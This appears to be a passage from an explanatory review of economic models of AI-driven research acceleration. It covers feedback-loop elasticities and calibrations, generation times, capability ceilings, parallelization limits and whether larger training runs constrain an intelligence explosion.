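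They measure each response as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms raise the capability of AI systems, and more capable systems find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Existing ideas also affect discovery directly, with an elasticity that in Jones's equation is φ. With training compute and human labor fixed, progress accelerates if

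φ + (response of discovery to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

Suppose φ is 0.4, 1% better algorithms raise capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises the flow of discoveries by 0.4%. Each 1% gain in efficiency then raises the flow of discoveries by 0.4% + (2 × 0.4%), or 1.2%. Because this is more than 1%, progress accelerates.

The elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, does not appear in this condition. If experiments are scarce, AI capability has a smaller effect on discovery, and a direct measurement of that effect would reflect the scarcity. But σ still matters for the future, because it affects how quickly the effect weakens as AI labor becomes abundant. The loop also weakens where progress has a natural limit. For example, if a program already runs at half a chip's maximum speed, better code can at most double its speed.

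To use historical data, Cunningham and colleagues add one assumption, that all the inputs to research combine into a single quantity of effort. The condition then becomes

returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

They estimate the first factor by dividing growth rates. They calculate the growth of effort as an average of the growth in staff, experimental compute and AI labor, weighted by spending as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI.

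### A calibration with the numbers available

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Past models scored about 0.065 points higher for each 1% increase in training compute. The researchers assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as compute, and they define capability as the exponential of the index, so the third factor is 6.5. They set the returns to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year.

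Acceleration then requires the remaining factor to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by that much.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies then had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. A rate of 15% per point would require a nearly twelvefold gain.

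At 9%, a discovery that improves efficiency by 1% leads to a further gain of 0.56%, then 0.32% and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. This feedback loop cannot keep progress accelerating without more chips or people.

The response of effort to capability is the most uncertain of the three factors, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. The fourfold gain is staff's own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. It comes from a report on Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points measure the distance to Claude Opus 4.8. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. Gains in staff productivity also raise research effort by less if experiments do not speed up.

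The returns of 1 are also a rough guess. The figure for software progress comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and the companies do not publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labor. The comparison can change a good deal under other plausible values:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain achieved per point |
|---|---|---|
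| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% |
| Software improves tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Labor is a third of research effort, and only labor speeds up | 15% | 3% |
| Tenfold software progress and twofold productivity | 7% | 4% |

If the fourfold figure were right, the conclusion would reverse at about sevenfold software progress a year, well within Epoch AI's range. The more likely errors in the productivity figure are in the opposite direction. The calibration is therefore better evidence that the loop was, on average, not far above the threshold than that it was safely below it.

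Even a strong feedback loop might speed up only some of what AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing code against a clear score, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. If only the narrow capabilities used in AI research improve faster, an index of general benchmarks might not show the acceleration.

### Whether the loop is getting stronger

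An average over 16 points doesn't show any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to matter more, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could do useful research. A second way of estimating the response of effort to capability shows why it should rise. This method multiplies AI labor's share of research spending by the number of extra copies equivalent to one more point of capability.

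Older data suggest that one point has the same effect as about 15% to 30% more copies, though that estimate combines two studies of earlier models. When AI does 1% of the research, another point adds at most 0.3% to effort. For another point to add 15%, AI labor would have to account for at least half of research spending. If experiments kept taking two-thirds of the budget, AI labor could never exceed a third of spending, and another point would add at most 10%. That would be enough for acceleration if returns were 2, but not if they were 1.

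Company reports indicate that AI's share is growing quickly. OpenAI reported a 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for AI coding, but the starting level is unknown. Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the work with only high-level supervision in August 2026 is more useful here. If we use 26% as an estimate of AI labor's share of spending, another point of capability would have increased research effort by 4% to 8% that month.

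AI systems are also getting better at judgment. When Anthropic tested decisions about what to do next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. According to company reports, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but often fail at complex debugging.

However, more AI labor may not help for long on a single problem. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Each 1% improvement took about $2,500 of human labor. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and colleagues infer that extra spending on AI labor quickly loses its effect, at least with the models METR tested.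 More capable models might keep finding improvements for longer.

The later estimate that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast is lower than the fourfold survey figure, but it covers all research rather than staff productivity. Spread over 16 points, the increase is about 3% per point if progress is proportional to effort. The recent rise could be much steeper. If AI's contribution was 1.2-fold in May 2026, as one version of the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes, then effort grew by about 42% in the following months. That would meet the 15% threshold if Anthropic's models gained less than about 2.3 points in that time.

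Anthropic's models had been gaining at least nearly one point a month, so 2.3 points corresponds to less than three months of progress. With the later figures, the long-run average is still below the threshold, but it is doubtful that the most recent gains were. The figures cannot settle the question because none comes from a comparison of research output under two models with known scores.

A company could make that comparison itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial in which some teams use a newer model and others an older one, to measure how much extra capability raises productivity. If returns were 1, models five points apart would have to differ by a factor of about 2.2 in the research effort they make possible, which would be much easier to detect than a 15% difference between neighboring versions.

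## Whether the standard law of motion holds when research grows very fast

Estimates of the returns to research come from years in which AI companies' staff and compute grew two- to fourfold a year. Forecasters put these estimates into a law of motion with constant exponents and apply it to a period in which research labor might grow a thousandfold or a millionfold. The exponents may not stay constant over so wide a range. A power of A is convenient, but many other functions would fit a few years of steady growth just as well.

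Critics object to extrapolating the equation because each round of improvement takes time, only so many researchers can usefully work at once, and some discoveries are of little use without larger training runs. Each of these limits could stop research from accelerating, delay the acceleration, or merely keep it from reaching infinity.

### Acceleration without a singularity

In the standard equation, dA/dt = C·A^m, any m above 1 produces both accelerating growth and a singularity. Tadepalli therefore gets the same conditions for an explosion under either definition. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this happens only because the equation uses a power of A. He replaces the power with a general function:

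dA/dt = f(A).

Growth eventually outpaces every exponential if f(A) is always positive and the growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit. A singularity requires more. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If this integral is finite, A becomes infinite at time t*. If the integral is infinite, A stays finite at every date.

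With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the integral equals 1, so the singularity comes at time 1. With f(A) = A·log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises slowly as A grows. The integral up to level A is then log(log A) minus a constant, which increases without limit, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t). If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 1.1 million after three and about 5 × 10^44 after five.

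Such a function could arise if A counted AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from one another. Ord admits that the range of such functions is narrow. If ideas also got slightly harder to find, growth would no longer outpace an exponential. This possibility alone is therefore a weak objection to the standard equation. It rules out only the singularity and does not prevent or delay acceleration.

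Forecasters can learn only so much from measurements, because the integral depends on f at every level of A, including levels that no company has reached. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard equation, a rising growth rate means that a singularity is coming. But if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which grows about 1,300-fold in the first year but never becomes infinite.

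Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about f, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. This criticism does not apply to the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, because they ask only whether growth is speeding up now and expect the elasticities to change.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

The standard equation leaves out the time a company takes to train a new model with its latest discoveries. Ord defines the generation time as the time needed to complete one cycle of the feedback loop. He shows that a singularity is impossible if the generation time stays above some minimum, because only finitely many generations then fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount.

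If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches a singularity after one year. Suppose instead that improvements take effect only when a new generation arrives, every tenth of a year. Research continues at the old pace in between, so each generation adds 0.1·A². A is then only 6.1 after one year, but about 16,000 after a year and a half. With six-month generations, A takes three years to reach 53,000. The delay removes the singularity and postpones the fastest growth, but doesn't stop the acceleration.

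A singularity is possible if the generations get shorter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI systems that do research develop faster chips and then run on them, each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the singularity comes four years after the start.

More generally, Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total is infinite and there is no singularity, however large the improvements. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and even improvements that shrink as 1/n are enough to produce a singularity.

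Doubling times can shorten because generations arrive faster or because each one brings a larger improvement. Suppose each generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16. The average doubling time falls from six months to three months and then to six weeks, as it might before a singularity. All of this acceleration comes from larger improvements, and at some point it becomes hard to believe that a single new model could be thousands of times better than the last.

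Defenders of the standard equation can answer that much of the feedback can happen without a new model. Better code for running existing models and better tools for AI agents take effect within days. When the AI Futures Project added training runs to its simulation, takeoff slowed only somewhat. Defenders can also point out that the standard equation usually describes growth in the efficiency of AI labor. As Ord notes, AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, so the equation may understate how fast research could go.

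### How an explosion would end

Generation times are unlikely to shrink to zero. According to Ord, a loop takes seconds for an AI agent that redesigns the software around it, months for better pretraining, and decades for a successor to the machines that print advanced chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so they would probably stop producing improvements unless the slower loops advanced too.

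Suppose the first generation takes 13 weeks, each generation raises efficiency by 20%, and each takes 10% less time than the last. If generations can keep getting shorter without limit, infinitely many fit into 130 weeks. If no generation can take less than a week, they reach that minimum after about 121 weeks, when 25 generations have raised efficiency 95-fold. Efficiency then grows exponentially at 20% a week, or about 13,000-fold a year, compared with twofold a year at the start.

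The two paths are identical until week 121. An equation with a singularity would therefore describe most of this acceleration correctly and go wrong only in the last two months before the predicted singularity. Ord finds this kind of path plausible, with progress first exponential at the speed of human research, then speeding up as automation shortens the loop, then exponential again at machine speed, and finally leveling off near some ceiling.

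Ord thinks the ceiling may be lower than the limit of intelligence. The best possible neural network might be far worse than some other kind of algorithm, and the best silicon chip far worse than physics allows. Training data might lack the information needed for certain skills. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. Progress could also stall well before any of these limits because of weaknesses in the AI systems that started the process.

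A power law has no such ceiling, so A eventually passes every level even when ideas get steadily harder to find. Defenders of the equation have already amended it to add a ceiling. Forethought's model includes "effective limits" on software, and returns fall as software approaches them.

In a simple version, dA/dt = A^1.2·(1 − A/M), where M is the ceiling and A starts at 1. The growth rate of A rises until A reaches a sixth of M and then falls, so a more distant ceiling lets growth accelerate for longer.

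| Ceiling, relative to today's level | Highest growth rate, relative to the starting rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.2 |

All these ceilings rule out a singularity. A ceiling ten times today's level would prevent nearly all acceleration, while one a million times today's level would allow a great deal of it. The standard equation therefore needs two more numbers, the shortest possible generation time and the distance to the ceiling, and past growth rates contain little information about either. Ord suggests that regulators could require AI companies to report their current generation times.

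Faster research could be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

A measure of capability can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system never made a mistake on some set of tasks, its average time between failures would be infinite, even though its success rate had only risen to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, and that an AI system with an infinite time horizon could still be worse than people at learning from few examples.

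Whether progress is accelerating can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in rating points, but each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. A singularity appears on both scales, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same time. The choice of scale is a less serious problem for algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural unit in compute saved, than for indexes of general capability.

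### How many researchers can work at once

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, but it puts no limit on the pace of research. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries ten times as fast, and a million times as many make them a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible for very large numbers of researchers. Today's engineers, with today's tools, cannot double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them work on it, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps must follow others.

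Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, which is whatever lets researchers divide up their work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. A good simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents also counts. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the labor available and the labor that this technology can put to use.

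In AI research, some of the difficulty lies in the experiments, because some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. Extra chips allow more runs at once, but they can't make each run arbitrarily short. Coordination is also difficult, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different plans and learn from one another's results. They may be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects that switching from people to AI could greatly raise the number who can work together. Raising it further would take more research.

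What happens next depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as effective research labor grows, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than labor grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, research still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but cannot keep it accelerating.

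These cases are easy to express in the law of motion. Choose units for A so that λ and β both equal 1, which means that effort must double each time A doubles to keep the growth rate constant. Suppose AI labor grows as A², and that at the start all of it is just usable. With every quantity starting at 1, the results are:

| Usable labor grows as | Growth rate of A | Time to reach A = 1,000 | Singularity |
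|---|---|---|---|
| A² or faster | A | 1.0 | at time 1 |
| A^1.5 | √A | 1.9 | at time 2 |
| A | 1 | 6.9 | none |

If usable labor grew more slowly than A, the growth rate would fall. The algebra is the same as for experiments and labor when σ is close to zero, because the scarcer input determines effort. Parallelization technology also complements labor, and it too drops out of the condition for an explosion if better ideas improve it fast enough.

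Spare capacity at the start could matter a great deal. Suppose AI systems can initially coordinate 100 times as much labor as they have, and this limit grows in proportion to A. Labor reaches the limit when A is 100. Research is then growing 100 times as fast as at the start, and it continues at that rate. If the limit stays fixed, growth peaks at ten times the starting rate when A is 10 and falls back to the starting rate when A is 100. So Trammell's objection can block, delay or only cap an acceleration, depending on a quantity that hardly anyone has studied.

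Historical growth rates cannot supply it. Trammell thinks that research has usually been short of researchers rather than of ways to organize them, so the data come from a period when organization seldom limited research. The data could still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, neither model produces one.

Defenders can reply that AI researchers may think faster as well as being more numerous, which would shorten sequential steps. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports this with a thought experiment like the earlier one about OpenAI with slower staff. If we expect fewer, slower employees to make much less progress with the same compute, we should expect many fast AI researchers to make much more. This answers the coordination problem well, but faster thinking does not by itself shorten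 a training run.

Trammell also mentions ways to speed up research that do not depend on the number of researchers. AIs doing research could develop better judgment, and they would presumably not leave to start rival companies. They could eventually think in more varied ways than a human team, although copies of today's models tend to have the same biases.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much of researchers' time coordination takes up as the workforce grows. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) makes a related calculation about a company that moves AI researchers from capabilities research to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share of them only delays the singularity. If λ is 0.5 and half the researchers move, the singularity takes 41% longer to arrive. But moving a growing share can prevent it. Under one set of central estimates, growth becomes merely exponential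 if the share rises to 47% when capability is ten times today's level and 85% when it is a thousand times today's level. Coordination would have the same effect on growth if it took up the same share of researchers' time.

Trammell proposes measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, for a fixed period and finding the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then test how much that point moves when the agents have better coordination tools.

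The NanoGPT test by METR (2026) instead aimed to find the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. The agents' results came from a single run with rising costs. Their progress may have flattened because they had used up the easy improvements, in which case the flattening would be weak evidence about how many agents can work in parallel.

### Discoveries that need larger training runs

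The standard equation also relies on a particular way of measuring A. Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually calculate how much of a gain in capability extra training compute explains and attribute the rest to algorithms, much as Solow measured technical change. This method assumes that C = A·T, where C is capability and T is training compute, so a better algorithm multiplies capability by the same factor whatever the size of the training run.

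Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach and co-authors (2025) refuted this assumption by finding that pretraining algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. If research effort tripled every year, returns to research would be 0.37 at small scale and 0.83 at the scale of leading models. The lower figure matters for a lab that freezes its leading model's capability, because its training runs then shrink.

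In the extreme formula C = min(A, T)·T, if T is 100 and A starts at 1, a hundredfold improvement in algorithms raises capability from 100 to 10,000. Further improvements add nothing while T stays at 100. The minimum is a CES function with σ equal to zero, so algorithms and training compute are perfect complements. This limit would remain even if σ between researchers and experiments were high and experiments became cheaper.

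This objection goes further than Ord's because it implies that the acceleration itself can stop while the supply of chips is fixed. Once A exceeds T, AI researchers stop getting more capable. Algorithms might still improve, but progress could keep accelerating only through some other channel.

One such channel is the cost of running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a model with separate stocks of ideas for training AI systems and for running them. Even if better training algorithms no longer helped, better ways of running AI systems could let the same chips support more AI researchers, who could find further savings. This second loop can make research accelerate when the training loop is slightly too weak to do so alone. But more copies of an AI system that no longer improves may soon run out of improvements they can find, as the agents in the NanoGPT test seem to have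 done.

If the supply of chips grows, the objection implies that the gains from new algorithms are delayed. In the extreme formula, doubling training compute doubles capability while A is below T, but quadruples it once A is well above T, because larger runs can use algorithms that smaller runs could not. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that pace, capability would grow 16- to 25-fold a year until the unused algorithms ran out. A lab that had spent two years on algorithms it could not yet use might advance very quickly when new chips arrived.

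The main reply is that labs looked for such algorithms because their compute was growing. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a world in which researchers already know how to build superintelligence and lack only the chips to do it efficiently. The real world may differ because labs have little reason to search for algorithms they lack the compute to run, and no way to test them. By the same logic, a lab whose compute had stopped growing would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent.

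Progress on small models gives this reply some support, because it has been fast on at least one well-defined problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's original accuracy at predicting text by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is roughly 2.5-fold a year, as fast as Gundlach and co-authors found for leading models. However, the people working on this problem could borrow ideas that others had first tested in larger runs, and predicting text as well as GPT-2 falls far short of doing research.

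The reply also requires that enough useful small-scale algorithms exist and that researchers can find them once they start looking. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. A company could go further by assigning some teams to improve models on a fixed training budget for a year or more. If those teams progressed as fast as teams whose budgets grew, a fixed supply of training compute would be a much weaker obstacle than past progress suggests.
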